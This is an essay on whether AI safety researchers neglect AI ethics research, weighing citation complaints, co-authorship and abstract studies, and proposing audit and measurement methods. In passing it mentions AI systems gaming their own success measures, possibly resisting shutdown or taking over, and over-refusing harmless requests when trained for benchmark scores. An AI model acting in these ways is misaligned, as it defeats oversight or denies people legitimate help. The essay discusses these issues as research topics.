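# Calls for AI Safety Researchers to Cite and Build on AI Ethics Research

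## What AI ethics scholars ask of AI safety researchers, and the replies

AI safety and AI ethics are both fields of research on the harm AI systems can do. AI safety researchers try to prevent harm from capable systems, above all from misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), misuse and loss of human control. AI ethics researchers study harm to people and groups, including discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. The fields have many problems in common, but few people read research from both. Some ethics scholars complain that safety researchers overlook or reinvent earlier work on fairness, accountability and the social setting of AI systems. They ask safety researchers to cite that work accurately and build on it.

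The request concerns citational practice, meaning whom researchers choose to cite and for what. Citations give researchers credit, which helps them get jobs, grants and invitations to advise governments. Citations also shape what people read, because most people enter a literature through the references of a paper they already have. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that the borders of a field also influence what researchers read and whom outsiders treat as experts. Not reading relevant work can lead to concrete mistakes. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, mention that some mathematical criteria of fairness cannot hold at the same time. A safety team that sets out to train a "fair" model without knowing this may promise something mathematically impossible.

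### Two separate histories

The AI safety field grew out of a worry that machines might escape human control. Andrus and colleagues connect it with writing on a "technological singularity" and with books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors gave the field a technical agenda with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", on accidents caused by poor design, such as when a program games its own measure of success. In early 2021, safety researchers still had no conference of their own. They met at workshops of the large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, and published much of their work on web forums without peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes AI safety as a separate intellectual ecosystem, without academia's baggage and perhaps without some of its strengths.

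Andrus and colleagues trace research on fairness in machine learning to other sources, including older studies of bias in computer systems, work on discrimination in data mining, and an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into racial inequality in software that courts use for pretrial detention. Legal scholars were also arguing that such systems could break anti-discrimination law. A workshop at ICML grew into FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which first met in 2018. AIES, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, began the same year. In 2021 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had left Google after a dispute over a paper on language models, founded DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute, to do this kind of research outside the large companies. The field now covers biased algorithms, breaches of privacy, the use of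 artists' work without consent, and the concentration of power in private hands.

After ethics scholars attacked the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, commentators began to write of a "schism". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejected the word in a July 2023 post: "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". Her point is that the two fields were never one. Their separate origins support this, though Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas fairly describe today's communities as overlapping. In a later survey article in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) also denies that "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies, which would mean the two fields have no common object of study.

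Critics who share Bender's view that the two groups were never one community ask safety researchers for credit and a different research agenda, not for reconciliation. A safety researcher who responds by inviting them to a joint workshop has not addressed either request.

Calls to cite AI ethics research often combine four complaints: that safety researchers fail to credit earlier authors, reinvent known methods, cite works without engaging with them, and define their problems too narrowly. A paper can have one of these problems without the others, and each requires a different remedy.

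### Missing credit

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who studies the AI safety community, made the complaint about credit in a 2024 interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Ahmed said that for many years before any community called itself "AI safety", people were working on problems with hiring software that learns from the CVs of mostly white, Ivy League men, and with face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person.

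AI safety researchers came later than AI ethics scholars, but their work got the label "safety" and the considerable benefits that came with it. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), an article in *Science*, remarked that the major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from current systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models. If money follows the label, earlier authors who go uncited can lose funding as well as recognition.

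The best defence is that authors need to cite only the work they use and earlier work on anything they present as new. A paper on whether models conceal their goals from testers need not cite a study of CV screening just because both discuss harm. This defence covers a large part of the safety literature, but it fails when a safety paper makes claims about bias, fairness, accountability or auditing, because ethics researchers had already written about those subjects. Ahmed's chronology establishes who first worked on a set of problems, but to show that someone went uncredited, a critic still has to identify a specific paper and the work it failed to cite.

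### Reinvented methods

Reinvention means presenting as new a concept or method that another field has already published. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who are sympathetic to safety research, come closest to working out this charge in detail. They observe that many of the catastrophic risks that safety researchers list are "scaled up" versions of risks that scholars of social harm have studied well. Their example is AI that undermines democratic processes until people permanently lose political power. Research already exists on how AI distorts democratic politics. They also note that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that both are in the training text. A researcher trying to remove bomb-making instructions from a model's output could expect to learn from people who have tried to remove hate speech.

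The points above concern recurring problems, which can recur without anyone having solved them. There is less evidence about methods. Andrus and colleagues find that formal work in AI safety relies on mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to produce a desired outcome among self-interested agents. This work starts from objectives and assumes perfectly rational agents, and in their view it inherits long-running controversies about those assumptions. Borrowing tools without taking up the debates about them is a serious failing, but it is different from reinventing the tools.

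Safety researchers can also point to work with no obvious predecessor, such as scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise a model that knows or can do more than its supervisor. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge, who may be unable to check the answer directly but may be able to tell which side defended its position better. Researchers can test such a technique on a task where the model is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert, who then assesses how well the supervisor did. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering, which reduces harm from engineered systems such as aircraft.

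Critics therefore have to show, method by method, that safety researchers present existing ideas as new. Auditing looks like a promising method to check. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite proposals from 2020 and 2022 for auditing AI systems throughout their development and deployment. A later safety paper that presented such audits as a new idea would be some evidence for the criticism.

### Citation without engagement

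An author can cite a work without building on it. In February 2021 Andrus and colleagues compared AI safety with fair machine learning and with what they call human-in-the-loop autonomy, which covers robots, vehicles and power grids whose designers have to model the people around them. They found that the three fields overlap in substance but "lack discursive engagement and cross-pollination". Safety research centred on the danger of extinction, fairness research on inequity, and autonomy research on accidents. Studies of co-authorship have since measured how separate the safety and ethics fields are.

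The same paper gives an idea of what engagement would involve. It takes up five "abstraction traps" that Andrew Selbst and colleagues had described at the 2019 FAccT conference:

- In the framing trap, researchers draw the boundary of the system too tightly and leave out people or institutions that determine the result.
- In the portability trap, they carry a solution into a setting it does not fit, as when they handle bail decisions like loan decisions.
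- The formalism trap is the belief that a mathematical definition has captured what people mean by a word such as "fair".
- The ripple effect trap is the failure to see how a technology changes the social system that receives it.
- The solutionism trap is the assumption that a social or political problem has a technical solution at all.

Andrus and colleagues advise technical researchers to work through Selbst and colleagues' abstraction traps in reverse order, starting with whether a technical solution is worth designing. They criticize safety research for considering ripple effects in a narrowly formal way. With driverless cars, for instance, most technical researchers have treated the effects on traffic and roads as features to model, and have not asked whether such cars should dominate transport. Taking this argument seriously might lead researchers to change their research question,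 which merely adding a citation to Selbst would not do.

Safety researchers can answer, with some evidence, that the neglect is mutual. Andrus and colleagues fault all three fields, citing the confusion of loans with bail as an error in fairness research. Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) sets out the case for extinction risk in a few premises: machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world are possible, they may come fairly soon, and unless someone aligns their goals with human values, they may put other goals first. Häggström finds that ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely say which premise is false. Häggström, a mathematician, admits to writing from the safety side and offers one panel debate as the typical example, so the paper is closer to testimony than measurement. Still, the pattern is familiar from the polemics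 of 2023. Neither side's neglect excuses the other's, so safety researchers who have skipped the fairness literature cannot defend themselves by saying that fairness researchers haven't read Bostrom.

Some of the neglect is unintentional and comes from how papers are published and reviewed. In the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. They had collected papers that had struggled to get published, and Metcalf recalled that earlier reviewers, even at interdisciplinary computing venues, objected when authors named power or seemed negative about the community. An engineer who searches only the machine learning conferences will therefore miss part of the ethics literature. Safety forums also have no referees, so nobody has the job of telling an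 author which literature is missing.

### Problems defined too narrowly

The most ambitious complaint is about how safety research is done rather than whom it cites. Lazar, a philosopher, and Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued in 2023 that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Such an approach considers an AI system together with the people, institutions and uses around it, because harm can arise from any of them. Some safety researchers have accepted this argument. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* cites the article and proposes research that would extend safety work in this direction.

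*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) offers a sociological explanation of why a field might keep a narrow agenda after critics have pointed it out. It describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, whose founding ideas come from effective altruism (the attempt to do the most good with one's money and career), longtermism (a moral concern for the far future) and the study of existential risk. It examines four places where this community sustains itself: web forums and career advising, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. For example, a student can meet the ideas on a forum, take career advice from people who hold them, and later write papers for the same readers.

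*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) is much harsher. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities, rests on values that descend from Anglo-American eugenics, and that its promoters use the language of safety to escape accountability. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks. Burrell gave Hendrix the example of a tool for diagnosing disease, which people can understand and control far more easily than a machine meant to answer every question. Citing more ethics research could not answer this criticism, because Gebru and Torres object to the whole project of making AGI safe.

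The obvious reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Whether a capable system would resist being switched off does not depend on who first asked the question. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan doubts that the label “TESCREAL” explains anything about the people it covers. Ahmed and colleagues' position is easier to defend because they claim less. Their aim is descriptive, and they argue that knowing how a community arrives at its beliefs helps in weighing them.

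The usual reply to Lazar and Nelson is that the two fields study different problems. Häggström puts this politely, saying that safety research is about what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, while ethics research deals with present technology. The venture capitalist Mike Solana was ruder in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, accusing people of deliberately confusing the survival of civilisation with the question of who appears in generated pictures. If either is right, safety researchers have little need for the ethics literature.

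Harding and Kirk-Giannini have examined this reply most carefully. They defend what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. Work on bias and privacy then counts as safety research.

One question is whether the definition explains what holds the field together, and here they have a strong argument. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Its central topics, such as robustness against attack, training on human preferences and the study of a model's internal workings, have no special connection with catastrophe. A definition that covered only catastrophic risk from future systems would exclude much of safety researchers' work.

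Harding and Kirk-Giannini also judge the definition by whether it helps to reduce harm, but their argument here is weaker than it looks. They imagine one research community that ranks projects purely by expected reduction in harm, and a second that does the same but considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. They conclude that the first does better, but this follows from the setup, because an unrestricted search never does worse than the same search with a restriction. Real communities specialise rather than rank projects that way, and a wider definition might spread money and attention thinly without improving anybody's priorities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the fear that catastrophic risk would lose out by saying that it would keep its priority wherever that was justified. They suspect that it is not justified, which many safety researchers dispute.

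The remaining argument weakens the "different problems" reply but does not refute it, because a researcher with a narrow question may still need to read widely to answer it. Oncologists and cardiologists also study different problems, yet each is expected to recognize when a patient's problem belongs to the other specialty. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly say that researchers on AI deception should draw on sociotechnical work on misinformation.

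Tech Policy Press' *From doomsday to due diligence* responds to the objection that fixes for present systems will not scale to superintelligence. It argues that safety engineering has always advanced step by step, as aviation did by learning from failures. The comparison helps only if people survive the failures. Early aircraft crashed one at a time, whereas people who fear loss of control worry about a failure that nobody would survive to investigate.

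The ownership objection comes from the ethics side. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) was uneasy about a speech in which US Vice President Kamala Harris widened "AI safety" to include threats to individuals and communities, because the speech still based policy on the idea of safe AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede part of this. Questions about who may legitimately hold power, or what justice requires for people a system has already harmed, are not only about preventing harm, so they fall partly outside even the broadest definition of safety. A safety researcher who declares that ethics is now part of safety may mean it generously but still seem to be claiming someone else's field.

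### Whether extinction risk distracts from present harms

The four complaints are often confused with a separate dispute over whether attention to extinction risk draws attention away from harms that AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one form of this claim, that talk of extinction raises hype and investment and the hype then crowds out present harms. It finds each step open to doubt, since the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on public opinion in three survey experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risk, others read five about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group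 read nothing. The existential items made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which stayed the greater worry throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, but the larger third experiment found no such drop. These results are good evidence against a simple trade-off in newspaper readers' concerns. Most critics, however, are concerned about budgets and legislation, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle whether a trade-off exists there. Häggström cites an early study that found attention and resources for AI ethics rising during 2023, after extinction risk had reached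 the headlines, though too much else happened that year to say what caused the rise.

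## Testing whether safety research ignores earlier work

The complaints about missing credit and reinvention concern what safety papers cite, so the direct test would be to count citations. No published study appears to have counted citations between AI safety and AI ethics. Three large studies have instead compared the fields by who writes papers together, what the abstracts mention, and how similar the texts are. This evidence is indirect, and several of the studies' headline figures are weaker than they appear.

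### Who writes papers together

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept a paper if it matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and a language model then classified it as mainly about one of the two fields. They used the remaining 6,442 papers to build a co-authorship network, which links researchers who have written a paper together.

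Their main result is a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that 83.1% of the links join two members of the same field. They report that this is statistically significant but do not give the percentage expected by chance. Their other percentages imply two groups of roughly equal weight, so about 51% of links would be within a field if people chose co-authors without regard to field. This large gap is the study's best evidence that the fields are socially separate.

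It is less clear which authors the 83.1% figure covers. An author counts as "pure" safety if none of their papers matches an ethics keyword, and as pure ethics if none matches a safety keyword. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 27.0% are pure safety, 22.0% are pure ethics and 51.0% are mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between authors who work exclusively in one field. This can't be right, because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, since any keyword in it would make one of them mixed. If the count covered only pure authors, homophily would be 100%. Links between the fields must involve mixed authors, whom the count apparently assigns to the field they lean towards. The network therefore looks divided even though about half of the authors with two or more papers have published work that matches both lists.

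Some of those authors may be labelled mixed only because the keywords are loose. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "AI transparency", while the ethics list includes "transparency". When Roytburg and Miller tried the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the safety list wrongly picked up 41.3% of the papers it should have rejected, and the ethics list 56%. The language model later removed many irrelevant papers, but each author's label still comes from the keywords.

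Homophily is also inflated because co-authors share the papers that determine their labels. Someone with two papers gets about half of their label from each, so they will tend to match their co-authors whatever else those people work on. The study tests for significance by shuffling the labels at random, which removes this built-in agreement and makes the test too easy to pass. A stricter test would label each author using only the papers they wrote without the co-author they are being compared with.

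Roytburg and Miller also argue that the two fields are connected through a handful of people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and measured how many of these chains run through the best-connected authors. They repeated the measurement on two kinds of artificial network, one that keeps the real links but shuffles the safety and ethics labels, and another that keeps each author's number of links but rewires them at random.

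| Share of shortest safety–ethics paths | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 1%, after removing 100 authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled so that they mean nothing, 52.9% of the paths still run through the top 1% of authors. Well-connected people are on most of the paths between any two groups in a network like this, so the divide between the fields can explain only about five percentage points of the real network's figure. The paper treats the fall to zero after 100 authors are removed as a sign that the connection is fragile, and states that the drop "far outpaces" the artificial networks. But both artificial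 networks also fall to zero, and the share of paths running through the top 5% falls further in them than in the real one.

In both the preprint and the 2026 proceedings version, the abstract mistakenly attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of *papers*. The table behind the claim measures the top 5% of *authors*. Anyone who quotes the 88.1% should also quote the 86.4% next to it.

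The figures on distance have a similar weakness. Of the safety–ethics pairs, 16.9% are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% in a network with random labels. An appendix to the preprint gives figures of 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five links of a random safety researcher than of another random ethics researcher. Much of the gap seems to exist because safety researchers are closely tied to each other and ethics researchers are loosely tied to everybody.

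Even a perfect co-authorship study could not show that safety researchers ignore earlier work, because researchers mostly cite people they have never worked with. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy signal, and they concede that their results measure social and institutional separation, not a lack of intellectual exchange.

### What safety abstracts mention

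A second study, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), looks at the content of the papers. Silva and Oduro argue that AI cannot be safe while anti-Black racism goes unaddressed, and they set out to measure how far safety research addresses it. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing. The other three are the ethics venues FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a smaller conference on equity and access in algorithms.

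They found 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Only 11.3% of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none names a Black community. Studies of human participants make up 1.1% of safety research and 10.5% of ethics research.

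The gap between 11.3% and 77.8% is partly a result of the definitions. Silva and Oduro class a paper as ethics because it studies harm to people and groups, so most ethics abstracts would naturally mention such harm. They also class a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They don't count catastrophic risk on its own as harm to people, so an abstract about human extinction can be recorded as mentioning no harm to people.

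Silva and Oduro acknowledge that race research is classified as ethics partly because of how they define the categories, and they offer three measures meant to be independent of those definitions. The first, how often safety papers mention race, is not independent, because the definition decides which papers are safety papers. The second is better. Of the 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, however they were classified, only three describe the racial harm in safety vocabulary. The third is where those papers appeared. The three ethics venues published 55% of them, compared with 2.5% of the whole corpus.

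They also emphasize that only 63 safety papers appeared at the ethics venues. These venues are small, so the low count does not by itself show avoidance. Safety papers make up 3.7% of everything published there, compared with 3.1% at the other seven conferences. By this measure, safety research is, if anything, slightly over-represented at the ethics venues.

Reading only titles and abstracts misses much of a paper's content, because an abstract has room for the main claim and perhaps the best numerical result. A safety paper could test its method on several dialects in section five, discuss racial bias in its limitations and cite a dozen FAccT papers, and still be recorded as not mentioning race. The study fairly records what safety authors choose to highlight, but it has no data on reference lists, which would show whether they credit earlier work.

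Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those in Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study for 4,317 papers that appear in both. They classify as ethics 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller call ethics, but classify as safety only 27.3% of those that Roytburg and Miller call safety. They count most of the rest as reliability research or ordinary machine learning. The two studies' findings on "AI safety" therefore describe largely different literatures. Both studies also leave out preprints and web forums, which may help to explain why Silva and Oduro's narrower safety class contains just 28 papers on scheming, control, dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined.

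Silva and Oduro point to a group of papers that were framed and published as ethics research but studied safety's own tools, including toxicity classifiers, methods for removing toxic output, and alignment training. These papers found that the tools harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. A later safety paper that proposes a toxicity filter without mentioning this work would be a good example of neglect.

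### Whether the texts are growing more alike

The third study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), compared 3,555 papers, including preprints. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES from 2018 on. Safety still has no such conference, so the study took its 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers.

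Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured similarity with a language model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two papers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. They averaged this over all pairs of a safety paper and an ethics paper from the same year, and the average rose over time. They also compared each field's new papers with the overall average of the other field, and found that safety papers had moved towards ethics more than ethics papers had moved towards safety.

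The rising similarity could mean that safety researchers are taking up ethical questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may also be raising it by making all scientific prose sound alike. A larger difficulty is that safety abstracts would also become more like FAccT abstracts if safety researchers were rediscovering the problems of the fairness literature without citing it, so rising similarity can't show whether they ignore earlier work.

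Another part of the same study comes closest to a direct test. A language model scored the full text of nearly every paper on how directly it engages with the other field's positions and how far it brings together the concerns of both fields. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers are disengaged from the other field. Only 163 papers are not, so at least nine in ten papers in each field are disengaged, however those 163 are divided between the fields. But the scores do not count citations. Under the scoring rules, a safety paper that covers fairness or privacy gets the lowest mark for engagement unless it also addresses the positions of ethics researchers or the relationship between the fields. In addition, many of the safety papers are about technical matters, such as keeping a system reliable when its inputs change, and it is hard to say what ethics research they should have cited.

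### How to audit citations

Counting citations between fields is technically straightforward. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) did it for AI as a whole in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, using publications going back to 1950. They found that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, whereas modern ones cite mostly mathematics and computer science. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, used the citation network around FAccT papers to study the conference's topics and values. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts how often other researchers cite 692 papers on AI bias. Papers on bias in health care had 76.7 citations overall for every one from inside the collection, so bias research has readers elsewhere. The totals do not show whether any of those readers work on AI safety.

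An audit of safety papers would start by sampling randomly within each of several topics, so that interpretability, the largest, does not dominate the sample. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a model, although it examines standards of evidence rather than citations to ethics. Its protocol calls for at least 30 papers from four areas (training on human feedback, safety evaluation, interpretability and robustness), with two people coding each paper and reporting how often they agree. A citation audit should also include preprints and define safety before anyone looks at a reference list. Because existing definitions overlap so little, it would be sensible to run the analysis with both a narrow one and a broad one.

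Suppose, with invented numbers, that the auditors sample 200 safety papers with 50 references each and find that 60 of the 10,000 references (0.6%) are to papers from FAccT, AIES and EAAMO. Those three venues published 2.5% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus. If safety authors picked their references at random from that corpus, the auditors would expect 250 references to the three venues, about four times as many as they found.

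The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them does not show that safety research neglects ethics. The 2.5% is a share of papers at ten conferences over six years, while the 10,000 references also include textbooks, older papers, journal articles and technical reports. If only 4,000 of the references were to those conference papers, the comparable figure would be 60 out of 4,000, or 1.5%, and the gap would shrink by almost half.

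The count also omits ethics research published elsewhere. Silva and Oduro found 65.8% of their ethics papers at machine learning and language conferences, so auditors should classify cited works by subject rather than venue. The baseline then has to change too, because ethics papers make up 6.1% of the corpus.

More importantly, authors don't pick references at random. They cite the models, datasets and methods they used, most of which come from their own subfield. A better baseline is a matched group of machine learning papers from the same venues and years that concern neither safety nor ethics. If 15 of that group's 10,000 references went to ethics venues, safety papers would be citing ethics research four times as often as the matched papers. The auditors could also count how often ethics papers cite safety research.

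The audit needs human judges to decide whether a particular omission matters, because no baseline can establish that. For each sampled paper, the auditors would search for ethics research that appeared at least six months earlier and that the paper does not cite. They would mix these works with decoys, some cited by the paper and some unrelated to it. The judges, drawn from both fields, would see the safety paper without its references and each candidate without its authors or venue. They would then decide whether the candidate anticipates something the paper presents as new, contradicts or limits one of its claims, offers useful background, or is irrelevant. Only the first two should count as neglect. Two judges should rate every pair independently. If they often disagree, the auditors will have learned that the fields have no common standard of relevance, which would be a useful finding.

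Suppose the 60 references are all relevant and come from 20 of the 200 papers, three from each. If the judges decide that 22 papers needed to cite ethics research, including those 20, then two papers fell short and the complaint is mostly wrong. If they decide that 80 papers needed to, including the same 20, then 60 papers fell short and the complaint is largely right, even though the share of references is 0.6% in both cases.

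The judges should also rate uncited work from machine learning and statistics, mixed in with the rest. Researchers overlook relevant papers in their own field too, so the audit would need to distinguish neglect of ethics research in particular from ordinary haste. If safety researchers miss relevant statistics papers just as often, they need to search the literature more carefully in general, and critics would have little reason to single out ethics.

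## Finding the earlier work and citing it accurately

Authors can run a small version of this audit on their own paper before they submit it:

1. Restate the problem in the vocabulary of AI ethics. A team that writes about "over-refusal", for instance, should also search for "false positives", "content moderation" and "disparate impact".
2. Search where ethics researchers publish. FAccT and AIES are the main venues, but Silva and Oduro found almost half of the papers focused on race at machine learning and language conferences, so the search should cover those too.
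3. Follow the idea back to its first statement through the reference lists of the papers that turn up.
4. Read the work, including its limitations.
5. Cite it for a specific claim, in a sentence its authors would accept as a description of what they found.

An idea's original source is often outside both fields. Ethics researchers have written a good deal about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the concept to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. A safety author should credit Cronbach and Meehl with the concept and the ethics researchers with applying it to AI. If a search finds no earlier work, the author can claim novelty with more confidence. An author who can't judge the papers a search finds can ask an ethics researcher to look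 at the list or join the project.

### Problems that both fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison of the two literatures can guide the search for earlier work. They sorted the papers by risk and found seven problems that both fields study, often from different angles.

| Shared problem | Typical safety topics | Typical ethics topics |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained decisions | Understanding and controlling a model's internal workings | Explanations that people can use to challenge a decision |
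| Misspecified systems | Wrong goals and requirements | Misunderstandings between people and systems, bias that emerges in use |
| Benchmarks and reproducibility | Inflated scores, leaked test questions | Unsuitable metrics, unfair outcomes |
| Weak governance | Reliability throughout a system's life | Liability and accountability |
| Opaque data | Memorisation and generalisation | Where data came from, intellectual property |
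| Data that change after training | Loss of performance | Loss of fairness |
| Malicious use | Attacks that defeat a model's safeguards | Impersonation, unethical commands |

They also found five shared areas of work on remedies: learning human values and preferences, resisting attack and misuse, mathematical foundations, human–AI interaction, and methods for explaining models.

The map also shows where a search will probably find little. For example, ethics papers rarely discuss collusion between AI agents. Safety researchers almost never use participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help design or assess it, so they would have to learn these from ethics research. Only one person sorted the papers, using titles and abstracts, so someone may still have studied a topic that is missing from the map.

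### Auditing a model before release

A safety evaluation usually tests a finished model for a list of dangerous behaviours. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, make testing the fourth of five stages in an audit that a company carries out on its own product before launch:

- Scoping: the auditors review the intended use and assess its likely social impact.
- Mapping: they record who is responsible for what, and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a systematic list of how the system could fail and what would follow.
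- Artifact collection: they gather documents such as model cards, which report how a model performs for different groups, and datasheets, which explain how a dataset came about.
- Testing: they try to provoke the failures on their list, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
- Reflection: auditors and engineers agree on what to fix, or recommend dropping the product, and file a record of the decisions.

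Listing the important failures before seeing any results is especially useful for safety teams, because auditors then can't as easily choose tests that suit the model.

The severity ranking would also improve many safety benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass–fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Benchmarks that don't distinguish levels of harm may count a rude reply and working instructions for a weapon as one failure each.

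Yu and colleagues estimate likelihood by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are. Anyone who cites their worked example should redo the arithmetic. For violence and extremism they list a refusal rate of 0.806 and a prevalence of 0.0079, which gives about 0.0015, but they report 0.0115. Their result for sexual content is also wrong, and swapping the prevalences of the two categories corrects both results.

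Raji and colleagues (2020) illustrate their audit with an invented company and do not test whether it prevents harm. They also warn that internal auditors share their employer's interests. Andrew Smart, joint lead author of the 2020 paper, later co-wrote *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which criticises model-focused auditing and documentation as rituals that nobody has validated. A safety paper can cite the 2020 framework for how to design an audit, but needs another source for evidence that audits work.

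### Checking what a benchmark measures

Social scientists call qualities like "safety" and "honesty" constructs, because they can't be observed directly and have to be inferred from things that can. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this approach to fairness research in *Measurement and Fairness*. They ask whether a measurement is reliable, meaning that repeating it gives similar results, and valid, meaning that it captures the construct.

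One of their examples is a model that selected American patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black.

A larger test set would not have helped. Jacobs and Wallach describe a measurement as the true value plus an error. Averaging many measurements cancels errors that vary randomly around zero, but not errors that are always in the same direction. Adding ten thousand prompts to a benchmark therefore makes its score more precise without making it a better measure of safety.

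Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity. Suppose a team measures a model's safety by how often it refuses harmful requests. The team could ask:

- Face validity: do the scores look plausible?
- Content validity: does refusal cover everything the team means by safety, including harm that builds up over a long conversation?
- Convergent validity: do the scores agree with established measures of the same thing?
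- Discriminant validity: do they partly measure something else, such as general capability?
- Predictive validity: do they predict anything outside the test, such as incidents after release?
- Hypothesis validity: do they support what researchers already have good reason to believe, for instance that removing safety training makes a model more dangerous?
- Consequential validity: what happens when developers train for a high score? The model might start refusing harmless requests.

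Some recent work on evaluation already uses these ideas. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade other models' answers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines convergent and discriminant validity across 56 benchmarks, including safety benchmarks. It describes a 2024 finding that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score. On such benchmarks, a laboratory could report progress on safety just by training a more capable model.

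### Drawing the boundary of the system

The five abstraction traps described earlier come from Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Their account of the framing trap is the most useful for safety evaluations. They describe three ways to draw a system's boundary. The narrowest includes only the model's inputs, outputs and accuracy. A wider one includes the choice of data and labels. The widest, which they call the sociotechnical frame, also includes the people and institutions that act on the output. A developer may guarantee that a tool for assessing defendants treats racial groups equally, but the guarantee can fail if judges follow only some of its recommendations.

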